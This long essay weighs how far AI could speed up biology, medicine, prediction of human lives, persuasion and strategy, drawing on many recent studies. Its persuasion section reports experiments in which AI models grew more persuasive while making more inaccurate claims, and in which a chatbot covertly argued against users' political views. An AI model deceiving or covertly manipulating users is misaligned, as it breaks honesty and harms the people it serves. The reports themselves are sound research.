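Most drugs fail because nobody can predict well what will happen when a molecule acts on a living system. McCarty gives a much simpler example in *Levers for Biological Progress*. When a biologist puts a gene from a small weed into the bacterium *E. coli*, usually nobody knows whether the bacterium will make a working protein until they try it.

*E. coli* is the most studied microbe, but hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes still have unknown functions. Its genes can also affect one another, and they form about 10 million pairs and 14 billion groups of three, so no laboratory could test every combination. Cells also have backup systems. When scientists deleted Akt1, an important gene, in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth, but the rest seemed entirely normal, perhaps because related proteins took over its function.

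Biologists also measure only a small part of what happens. Most methods record one kind of molecule at one moment and often kill the cell, so they miss how the cell changes from minute to minute. Primack and Rychlewski say there is sometimes too little data, but more often the data are too messy. Derek Lowe, who writes about drug discovery, says nobody knows how the data could be cleaned up for machine learning, and "we don't even know if it can be."

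Many researchers hope to get around this with a *virtual cell*, a computer model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven such deep-learning models in *Nature Methods*. They used data from human leukaemia cells in which experimenters had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. They trained the models on all of the single changes and half of the pairs, then tested how well the models predicted the effect of the remaining pairs on the activity of thousands of other genes.

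The seven models were compared with simple addition. If raising gene A increases the activity of a third gene by two units, and raising gene B increases it by three, addition predicts that raising both will increase it by five. None of the models beat this method. Addition ignores every way two genes might strengthen or cancel each other's effects, so the models had apparently learned very little about interactions, which are the main reason to want a virtual cell.

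Some researchers think such tests are unfair. Most genes barely respond to any one change, so a method that predicts little response scores well on average without being useful. A team at Shift Bioscience argued later in 2025 that learned models beat the simplest methods, such as predicting the average response, if the score gives more weight to the genes that respond. The Arc Institute in California also reported that its model, State, beat simple methods after training on data from many more cells. These results suggest the failure is less complete, but predicting which genes respond in a familiar kind of cell is still far from predicting whether a drug will help a patient.

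AlphaFold did much better than virtual cell models, partly because it could learn from well over 100,000 carefully measured structures in one format, and partly because a protein's sequence mostly determines its shape. A cell's response depends on its type, recent history and neighbours, and nobody has a comparable collection of measurements for that. Better models will get more out of the existing data, but running many more experiments is probably the quickest way to a good virtual cell.

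### A century of progress in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI would take biology and medicine as far in 5 to 10 years as human biologists alone would have taken them in 50 to 100. He imagines AI as a biologist that runs the whole research process, and doesn't think of it only as a tool for analysing data. The argument has three main parts:

- Better tools. Amodei thinks that over half of progress in biology comes from a few broad methods, such as gene editing with CRISPR, and that more talent would produce more of them.
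- Parallel experiments. Millions of copies of an AI could pursue many projects at the same time, even if each experiment takes as long as before.
- Better choices. A good scientist picks experiments that reveal more, so fewer of them have to follow one after another.

He is very sceptical that even this would fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

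The forecast of a century of progress in a decade is hard to reconcile with a median of 8.3 years in trials. At that pace, a drug that entered trials on the first day of the decade would be approved near its end, and one that entered in the third year would not be approved until after the decade was over. Unless AI also shortened the trials, the century of progress would consist mostly of discoveries that hadn't yet reached patients.

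Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to see any effect. Zasocitinib, for example, cleared the skin of 70% of patients, compared with 12% on a placebo. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs only about ten patients in each group to detect a difference that large. If the drug had cleared the skin of only 17%, the trial would have needed about 770 in each group.

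Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and the FDA authorised it that December. Making and testing the vaccine took nearly all of those 11 months. That was still far quicker than usual, because the vaccine worked very well, infections were common enough for the trials to produce results quickly, and governments paid companies to prepare for each stage before the previous one had finished.

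Even treatments with large effects have to be checked for rare harms. A trial has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. If the side effect takes five years to appear, the trial also has to last that long. An AI that could reliably predict side effects would change this, but it would need something close to a virtual human body.

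McCarty shares Amodei's hopes and agrees about most of the obstacles, but thinks the essay is too brief on the laboratory methods that AI would need. Putting a new piece of DNA into cells can take a week. *E. coli* divides every 20 minutes, and human cells about once a day. The price of making DNA fell 200-fold between 2000 and 2020, to about 10 cents a letter, but has not fallen since. Biologists also lose a lot of time to experiments that go wrong for obscure reasons. One London laboratory spent six months finding out that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket had ruined its results.

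Some of these obstacles are good problems for AI to work on. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes, or finding ways to copy DNA without cells. OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab* describes an experiment in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method of copying DNA, scientists tried them, and the model used the results to suggest more. After several rounds, the method produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA. One of the changes, which OpenAI describes as a new mechanism, added two proteins that work together, one to untangle the loose ends of the DNA and the other to guide each strand to its match. The result supports Amodei's first argument, although a higher yield doesn't by itself make the cells grow faster.

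Investors who pay for trials tend to be more pessimistic. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital told Primack and Rychlewski that AI will probably help with statistics and paperwork but not with the expensive work of running a trial at hundreds of sites. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners expects AI to disrupt the industry eventually, after regulators have changed their rules and AI has more data on cells and populations.

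Amodei's forecast seems most plausible for discoveries in the laboratory, where experiments are short and AI can run many at once. It is much less plausible for approved treatments, unless the new drugs work far better than most current ones or governments change how trials run.

### Waiting for people to age

Ageing is the hardest case. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan to about 150 years, but even if an AI designed the right drug tomorrow, it would take decades to see whether people who took it lived that long.

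An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Suppose a drug slows ageing by a tenth, so that people who take it for ten years age by only nine. After t years they are 0.1t years younger than they would have been, and their risk of dying has fallen to

2^(−0.1t/8)

of what it would have been. After two years the risk is only 1.7% lower, and after ten years it is 8% lower.

The number of deaths a trial must record before it can reliably detect such a difference is roughly

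31 / (ln r)²,

where r is the risk of dying with the drug divided by the risk without it. For a drug that cuts the risk by 20%, that comes to about 630 deaths, which a trial of 30,000 people aged 70 might record in little over a year. For a reduction of 1.7% it is about 100,000. A bigger trial can save time when a drug works quickly, but a drug that slows ageing needs years before there is much to detect.

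Researchers can test drugs on shorter-lived animals. In 2009, a large American study found that rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice even when they started taking it at 20 months old, well past middle age for a mouse. Such a study takes two or three years. But mice mostly die of cancer, while people often die of heart disease and strokes, so a drug that helps mice may do little for people.

The other way to shorten the wait is to use a *surrogate measure*, something that changes early and predicts the outcome that matters. Doctors already judge HIV drugs by the amount of virus in the blood and many heart drugs by blood pressure, because long experience has shown that improving these measures keeps people alive. For ageing, the leading candidates are *epigenetic clocks*, which use chemical marks on a person's DNA to estimate their age or risk of dying. In 2013, Steve Horvath built one that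 used 353 of these marks to estimate age to within about four years. Later clocks predict which people of the same age will die sooner.

A clock that predicts death could still mislead a drug trial. Grey hair also predicts death, but dyeing it doesn't make people live longer. Doctors learned this in the 1980s. Heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to steady their heartbeat. When researchers finally ran a proper trial with about 1,500 patients, the drugs did steady the heartbeat, but 63 of the patients taking them died, compared with 26 on placebo.

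The existing clocks also give conflicting results. In an American trial called CALERIE, about 220 healthy adults either ate normally or tried to cut their calories by a quarter for two years. Researchers later analysed stored blood samples using several clocks. One that measures the pace of ageing showed a slowing of 2% to 3% in the dieters, while others showed no significant change. Nobody yet knows which clock was right, and finding out from these participants will require waiting until they grow old.

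AI could speed this up by using old trials. Many trials of blood pressure drugs, statins and other treatments kept frozen blood, and researchers know which patients later died. They could thaw the samples, measure thousands of molecules and look for a change soon after treatment that predicted how much longer people lived. That would take good reasoning and a lot of laboratory work, but no new waiting. However, those drugs mostly protect the heart and blood vessels, so a clock built from these trials might not work for a drug that slows ageing as a whole. No one has yet shown that any drug does this in humans, so researchers would have to follow people on the first promising one for years before they could trust a clock to judge the next.

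## How well can people be predicted and persuaded?

Sociologists have followed thousands of children from birth, and so far surprisingly little of a person's future has proved predictable from their past. But AI can already persuade people, changing their minds in short conversations more effectively than expert debaters do.

### Predicting how lives turn out

In 2017, researchers at Princeton University held a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, using a survey of more than 4,200 American families with a child born around 2000. Contestants received thousands of facts about the families, from the child's birth to age nine, and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had struggled to pay for necessities. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), contestants submitted 160 models, and all performed poorly.

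The organisers scored each model with

R² = 1 − (the model's squared error) / (the squared error from guessing the average for everyone).

A perfect model scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reports that the best models reached about 0.2 on several outcomes. At that score, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average, because √0.8 is about 0.89. The winning models also did only slightly better than a formula with four variables that an expert had chosen.

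*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) expanded the test from six outcomes to 484 from the same survey, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average. The median improvement over a formula with a single variable was 0.01. Height was among the easiest outcomes to predict, with an R² of 0.62, but a formula that used only the child's sex and height at age nine did about as well.

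These models learned from only 2,121 families and used standard methods, so perhaps more data or better AI would have helped. In a Dutch contest that tested both possibilities, 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023 (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict*). All of them could use a detailed survey, and a smaller group could also use government records covering the whole Dutch population aged 18 to 45.

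| | Survey | Government records |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 1,382 | About 6 million |
| Of those who had a child, share the best model identified | 66% | 64% |
| Of those it picked, share who had a child | 91% | 55% |
| F1, which combines the two shares | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Advanced AI did not improve the predictions. On the government records, a language model and another network trained on sequences of life events each scored 0.57, slightly below an older method based on decision trees. Adding records beyond about 100,000 people hardly helped either.

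The survey scores look better partly because births were more common in that sample. But the best survey model also made smaller errors when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people. The survey's great advantage was its question about whether and when people wanted a child. A formula based on that answer alone scored 0.64.

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) try to get more out of small surveys. They write each event in a person's life as a short text record and train a language model on these records, so that the model can also use what it learned about human lives in earlier training. This could help when a survey covers few people, but it can't make up for questions the survey didn't ask.

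### Why the forecasts fail

A forecaster could understand a teenager perfectly and still predict a questionnaire score badly, because the questionnaire itself is inaccurate. Suppose that the score X is the teenager's true level T plus a random error, caused by a bad night's sleep or a misread question. Psychologists define the *reliability* of the questionnaire as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

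reliability = Var(T) / Var(X).

A perfect predictor would know T exactly. Since the error is unrelated to T, the correlation between T and X is

Cov(T, X) / √(Var(T) × Var(X)) = Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(X)) = √reliability.

If a questionnaire's reliability is 0.7, even a perfect predictor can't achieve a correlation above about 0.84, or an R² above 0.7. Better measurement can raise this limit. The average of four such questionnaires with independent errors has a reliability of about 0.90, which raises the highest possible correlation to 0.95. Consistent with this, Cantrell and colleagues found that outcomes combining several questions had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the rest.

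Poor measurement can't be the main problem, though. A reliability of 0.7 would still allow an R² of 0.7, and most outcomes in the American survey fell far below that. Births are also hard to predict, even though governments record them almost without error.

Chance explains some of the difficulty. Sivak and colleagues simulated people who differed only in age, whether they had a partner and whether they wanted a child. Chance determined whether a couple conceived in a given month, whether the pregnancy continued and whether contraception failed. Even a model given all other information about these people could reach an F1 of only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey task. The real ceiling is probably lower, because the simulation left out other chance events, such as unexpected separations.

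The remaining errors come from missing facts or from models that don't make full use of the facts they have. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) returned to 40 of the American families to look for the causes, using 114 long interviews. For example, a girl's grades might improve because a neighbour helps her with homework. A better survey at age nine could have recorded this help if it had already begun, but not if the neighbour moved in when she was 12. In that case, a more intelligent forecaster would have missed it too.

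In the Dutch contest, the five best models using the government records all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. It seems more likely that the records lacked the information needed to identify these people than that all five models overlooked the same subtle pattern. Predictions about individual lives therefore seem to be limited mostly by what is measured, and asking people a good new question may improve them more than building a better model.

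### Predicting the next choice

AI is much better at predicting someone's next choice in a laboratory experiment than the next six years of their life. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In a typical experiment, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines without knowing which pays better. The model reads the instructions and the person's choices so far, and predicts the next one.

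Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur predicted their choices better than psychologists' specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared. On average, it gave a probability of about 64% to the choice that the person actually made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published scores.)

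The team then tested Centaur on tasks less like its training data. They replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, added a third slot machine, and tried logic questions, a type of problem missing from the training data. Centaur predicted people's answers better than the original language model did each time.

Psychologists' theories had therefore missed some regularities in how people choose. It's harder to say how many are still undiscovered. To find out, researchers could give the same people the same choices twice and see how often they choose the same option. If people do so only 70% of the time, no model can come close to predicting 100% of their choices.

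Centaur's critics mostly object to the claim that it is a model of the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur specifies no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same answers in different ways. This is a good argument against treating Centaur as an explanation, but it doesn't make the predictions less accurate. It is still a reason for caution outside the laboratory, where a model that has learned only patterns may fail without warning when circumstances change.

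Another difficulty is that people react to predictions about themselves. In experiments described in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), the mere presence of an AI prediction led some people to give up a guaranteed reward, even though they knew nothing about the AI's accuracy. The effect remained even after they had repeatedly seen it predict their choices wrongly. Telling someone a prediction about themselves can therefore influence what they do.

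### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiments on AI persuasion, which involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, had a conversation with an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed.

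| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different final training | 3.5 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply | 2.3 for open models, about 0.6 for commercial ones |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.4 |

The AI was often less accurate when it was more persuasive. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

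AI also persuades better than the methods that campaigns already use. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. On one immigration policy, a conversation with an AI raised support by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. None of the 275 people who competed against AI in that paper's first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

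Most of the effect fades, however. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the team that tested the debaters contacted people again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

Persuasiveness rises by 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, so gaining ten points through scale alone would take about two million times as much computing power. Persuasion is still improving, but these returns are low. Among models that companies had finished training with their own methods, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness.

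One likely reason is that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information. In the contest with debaters, AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Across all the groups, persuasion rose by roughly the same amount with each tripling of the number of claims.

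The reader's time limits how far this can go. AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes an ordinary reader around eight minutes. Tripling the number of claims again would raise that to about 24 minutes, and few people would want to read that long. A more intelligent AI would have to choose better arguments instead of adding more. It may well learn to do that, but the experiments so far show little sign of a large gain from better arguments, though they didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

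### Acting against one's own interest

People lose nothing by changing an opinion. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

The best evidence against the prediction comes from an experiment with professional fundraisers. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. But when participants got another chance to donate four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

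Narayanan and Kapoor had already discussed an earlier test of this kind, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, and pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily. That objection is fair because many donors would be glad afterwards that they had given, so the AI may only have reminded them of something they cared about. Testing the prediction properly would require persuading people to do things they later regretted.

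Researchers could run a mild version of this test by giving each participant £50, warning them that someone will try to talk them out of it for no good reason, and comparing how often AI and skilled salespeople succeed. Persuading someone to give up £50 is still far from persuading them to hand over their savings. Con artists sometimes manage that, so the first evidence about whether AI can may come from police records rather than psychology experiments.

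### Why knowing what helps doesn't change habits

Getting people to do something good for them can be just as difficult. *The hard problems for superintelligence* notes that information alone doesn't make people eat well, exercise or stop smoking. This is partly because opinions and actions respond to different things.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested AI persuasion on 14,779 British adults with real petitions. In the second of two studies, a short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight methods for getting signatures. Helping people plan exactly what they would do worked better, and combining all the methods worked best. The researchers found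 no evidence that methods that changed more opinions also produced more signatures.

The conversations got signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause. This is encouraging for efforts to change habits, because many smokers already want to stop. But people sign a petition once, in about a minute, while a smoker has to resist again and again. Someone who has 20 urges a day and resists each one 99% of the time would have only about a one-in-four chance of getting through a week without smoking, even though their knowledge of the dangers would stay the same throughout.

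Older research on habits points the same way. In 2006, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had successfully changed what people intended to do. On average, behaviour changed only about half as much as intentions did. When Phillippa Lally and colleagues asked 96 volunteers to start a simple daily habit, such as drinking water with lunch, it took a median of 66 days to become automatic, and much longer for some people.

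An AI could help with this more than a leaflet can. It could learn when a person usually gives in and, a few minutes before then, suggest something else to do. But it can't shorten the 66 days, and the person has to keep listening to it. Some obstacles are also external, such as night shifts or a lack of money for better food. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test demanding behaviour such as dieting, so their results may not apply to it.

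### Years of private conversation

Most of these experiments involved a short conversation with a stranger. A person who confides in the same AI every day for years reveals far more to it, so the experiments may greatly underestimate how well AI will be able to predict and persuade people.

This argument is strong for prediction. The Dutch survey gave more accurate predictions than the government records because it asked people about their plans, and users often tell chatbots about theirs. An AI company could have survey-like answers from hundreds of millions of people, updated every day.

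Personal data helped little in the persuasion experiments, but this is also weak evidence about how much it would help in a long relationship. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their AI at most a person's opinion on the issue, a short explanation of that opinion and nine facts such as age and party. An AI that had talked with someone for years would know which arguments had worked on that person before. It could also keep experimenting, and AI learns best from this kind of practice with feedback.

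The most direct test so far had a much less dramatic result. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 Americans to use a chatbot in everyday life. After four weeks, the chatbot began quietly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

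| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

Hidden persuasion failed partly because the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to attempt it. The chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never encountered it. Even among those who did, views shifted by only about 0.09 points, and people whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. The group also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and was less willing to keep using it.

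This is good evidence that a company can't easily shift its users' politics by slipping in remarks. It is weaker evidence about what a trusted companion could do, because the chatbot's remarks were short and deliberately restrained, the participants knew they were in a study, and 12 weeks is a short relationship.

Other studies, also short, suggest that repetition matters. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people ask an AI for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how people dealt with the AI came mostly from repeated contact rather than from how much it knew about them. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes work by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, who found that repeated contact with a biased AI can make people's own judgements more biased. No one yet knows whether such effects build up over years or level off after a few weeks.

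### Studies that take years or that nobody may run

The only way to learn what ten years of confiding in an AI does to a child is to wait ten years. By then, the AI in the study would be long out of date. A quicker study could look for early signs, but as with ageing clocks, nobody knows yet which ones to trust.

Other questions can't be tested experimentally for ethical reasons. Researchers can't try to talk people into ruining themselves or assign children to bad homes to see what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the social harm from such experiments puts a hard limit on how fast AI can learn about people, since societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow a rapid increase in experiments on people.

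Researchers sometimes find an acceptable way to study a difficult question. In the early 2000s, a team in Bucharest studied how growing up in an orphanage affects children. Romania had very few foster families, so the team recruited and paid some, then randomly chose which of 136 young children in institutions would move to them. At four and a half, the fostered children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the others. The team learned this without making any child's life worse, but it took years, and they had to follow the children much longer to see how they grew up.

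A clever AI might find more opportunities like this by searching old records for natural experiments, such as lotteries that assigned places at popular schools at random. It could also test treatments on simulated people, using a model like Centaur. But researchers would have to check the simulation against real people before relying on it, which can take 20 years for the effects of a childhood.

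## What makes strategy hard when the rules and players are not fixed?

People are harder to predict when they gain from surprising whoever is predicting them, as when a general hides where the attack will come. Each side's best choice depends on what the other will do. For example, a shop cuts its prices when the shop across the road does.

Game theorists call any situation like this a *game*. It has players, moves, rules about who knows what, and payoffs, which measure how much each player values each outcome. A *strategy* is a player's complete plan for every position that could arise. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', so nobody can gain by changing plans alone. For each player,

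u(s, r) ≥ u(s′, r) for every alternative strategy s′,

where u is the player's expected payoff, s is the player's own equilibrium strategy and r stands for everyone else's. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, with a one-in-three chance for each move.

Chess has two players, a short list of legal moves and three possible results. In an *open-world game*, the players, moves, rules and payoffs aren't all known in advance and can change during play. Ukraine, for example, had almost no navy when Russia invaded in 2022, but it used missiles and remote-controlled boats full of explosives to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of its main port. Kodak spent decades competing with other makers of film, then lost its business to digital cameras. Two people negotiating over a house may discover that the seller would accept a lower price in exchange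 for staying until June, a deal neither could have listed beforehand because neither knew what the other would accept.

### How AI mastered Go, poker and Diplomacy

In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search explored where those moves might lead. The program played against itself, then adjusted the network to match the search and the final results more closely. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to zero.

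Poker players can't see each other's cards, and an opponent will exploit anyone who bluffs too predictably. The best programs learned by using a measure called *regret*. After a practice hand, the program calculates how much better each of its other choices would have done, then favors the choices with the highest regret in later hands. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these practice strategies approaches an equilibrium. In 2017, a program called Libratus used this kind of method to beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands.

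The board game Diplomacy has fixed rules, but self-play was not enough to master it because success depends on cooperating with people. Seven players negotiate in private, form alliances and often break them. Researchers at Meta trained one program purely by having it play against itself, without the negotiation, and its style of play didn't fit with that of programs that had learned from people. Their later program, Cicero, learned to talk from about 40,000 human games and planned its moves assuming that others would play roughly as people do. In 2022 it played 40 games online and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

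### What happens when the rules change

A change of rules isn't much of an obstacle if somebody can program the new ones. In 2020, DeepMind and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik tested nine variants of chess, including one without castling, by retraining the game-playing system AlphaZero for each. An AI system can't train this way when nobody knows the new rules well enough to simulate them.

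The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, give two reasons why AlphaZero's success may not carry over to the real world. Unlike the real world, chess allows few moves in any position, and a program can return to an earlier position and try another move. They also argue that an AI rewarded only at the end of a plan learns exponentially less as the plan gets longer. If each step has a 5% chance of ruining the plan, the AI will complete a 100-step plan about once in 170 attempts, but a 1,000-step plan only about once in 10^22.

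Newer models avoid part of this problem because they start with a lot of knowledge and rarely have to choose blindly. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence that AI can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game without millions of practice games. But the rules in these games never change, and no opponent tries to mislead the player.

Even in a familiar game, an opponent can create unfamiliar situations. In 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Researchers had trained another program to search for KataGo's weaknesses, and it revealed that KataGo often fails to detect when a group of its own stones that forms a ring is in danger. Pelrine learned to exploit this weakness and did so without a computer's help. KataGo's millions of practice games had done little to prepare it for a plan that good players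 never try.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

In 1950, John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, but his proof doesn't give a fast way to find one. Fast methods exist for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, if the payoff table is small enough to write down. For other games, computer scientists showed in 2005 and 2006 that finding an equilibrium is *PPAD-complete*, even with two players. This means it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a class of problems that always have an answer but for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, which is harder still.

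Large games may not fit in a computer's memory. If ten companies each choose between two prices, a full table of their payoffs has 10 × 2^10, or 10,240, entries. With 100 companies it has about 10^32. Many real games have structure that makes the table much smaller, and an approximate equilibrium is often good enough, so size is a soft limit here, as it is in exam timetabling.

A more basic problem is that a player who knows a game's equilibria may still not know what to do. Suppose two people each write down how much of £100 they want. If the demands add up to no more than £100, each person gets what they asked for. Otherwise they both get nothing. Demands of £50 and £50 are an equilibrium, and so are £80 and £20, because neither player can gain by asking for more or less. A perfect reasoner can list all these equilibria and still not know which one the other player expects.

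A less thoughtful player may even do better. When two players must agree on how to split £100, one who is known to insist on £80 whatever happens leaves a sensible opponent to choose between £20 and nothing. Greater intelligence doesn't help the opponent then, though it might have helped them find a way to commit first.

Even when a game has only one equilibrium, people may not play it. In 2005, a Danish newspaper asked its readers to pick a number from 0 to 100 and offered a prize for the guess closest to two thirds of the average. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. More than 19,000 people entered, and the winning number was about 21.6. Anyone who chose 0 because they expected everyone else to reason perfectly lost to people who better predicted what other readers would guess.

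A player may also misjudge how much an outcome matters to the others. Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 because they didn't expect Britain to fight for them. They were wrong about how much the islands mattered to the British government, and more calculation wouldn't have helped much without better evidence or better judgement of the evidence they had.

### Why competition has no ordinary saturation point

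A task like adding up a bill leaves no room for improvement once the answer is right. In a contest, the standard rises whenever an opponent improves. The Elo system used in chess makes it easy to see how. A player rated A who meets one rated B can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. In late 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee noted in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* that the best chess engine was rated 3545, and the best human, Magnus Carlsen, 2839. The table applies the formula to that engine and to an imaginary one rated 100 points higher.

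| Opponent | Engine rated 3545 | Engine rated 3645 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsen, rated 2839 | 98.3% | 99.0% |
| Another engine rated 3545 | 50% | 64% |

An extra 100 rating points would raise a chess engine's expected score against Carlsen by less than one percentage point, because that score is already close to its maximum. The same gain would add 14 percentage points against an equal engine, but if that engine also gained 100 rating points, both would return to 50%. More intelligence therefore keeps improving results only while it gives an advantage over others.

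In finance, companies have spent heavily on advantages that didn't last. In 2010, a company finished a cable between Chicago and the New York area that cost about $300 million and cut a message's round trip by about three milliseconds. Traders who didn't use it risked losing to those who did. Within a few years, rivals were sending messages even faster by microwave.

Skill at chess has a ceiling, because a perfect player can't improve. In top-level correspondence chess, where people may consult engines, most games now end in draws. Open-world strategy is less likely to reach such a ceiling, because a player who can't do better under the existing rules can look for a new product, weapon or ally.

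Competition is a reason to doubt that most everyday work will stop rewarding intelligence. A lawyer can draft a contract that is good enough, but a lawyer in court faces another lawyer who is trying to win. Selling, hiring and bargaining also involve some competition. But if both sides use equally good AI, their clients may be no better off than before.

### Forecasting contests between AI and people

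Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Strategy depends on forecasts like these, and several contests now test how well AI makes them.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in any model's training data. It compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that superforecasters once led the best AI by 0.017 Brier points, about a year of AI progress at the time. The institute expected AI to catch up in November 2026, give or take about a year.

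In July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It also became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In April, superforecasters still led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

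Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the comparison between superforecasters and AI systems in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from 2024 and came from superforecasters who worked mostly alone and seldom updated their answers, although teams usually do better. AI systems have since answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly repeat market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

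*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forecaster, gives that suspicion some support. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. On market questions, 442 did worse than the market price they were given, and none beat it by more than luck could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A program that only copied the price would have done about as well as either, so these questions can't show much about who has better judgement.

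Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest that avoids the problem of old human forecasts. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs, or bots, on the same new questions. If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability b and the professionals gave it p, the bots score

100 × ln(b/p).

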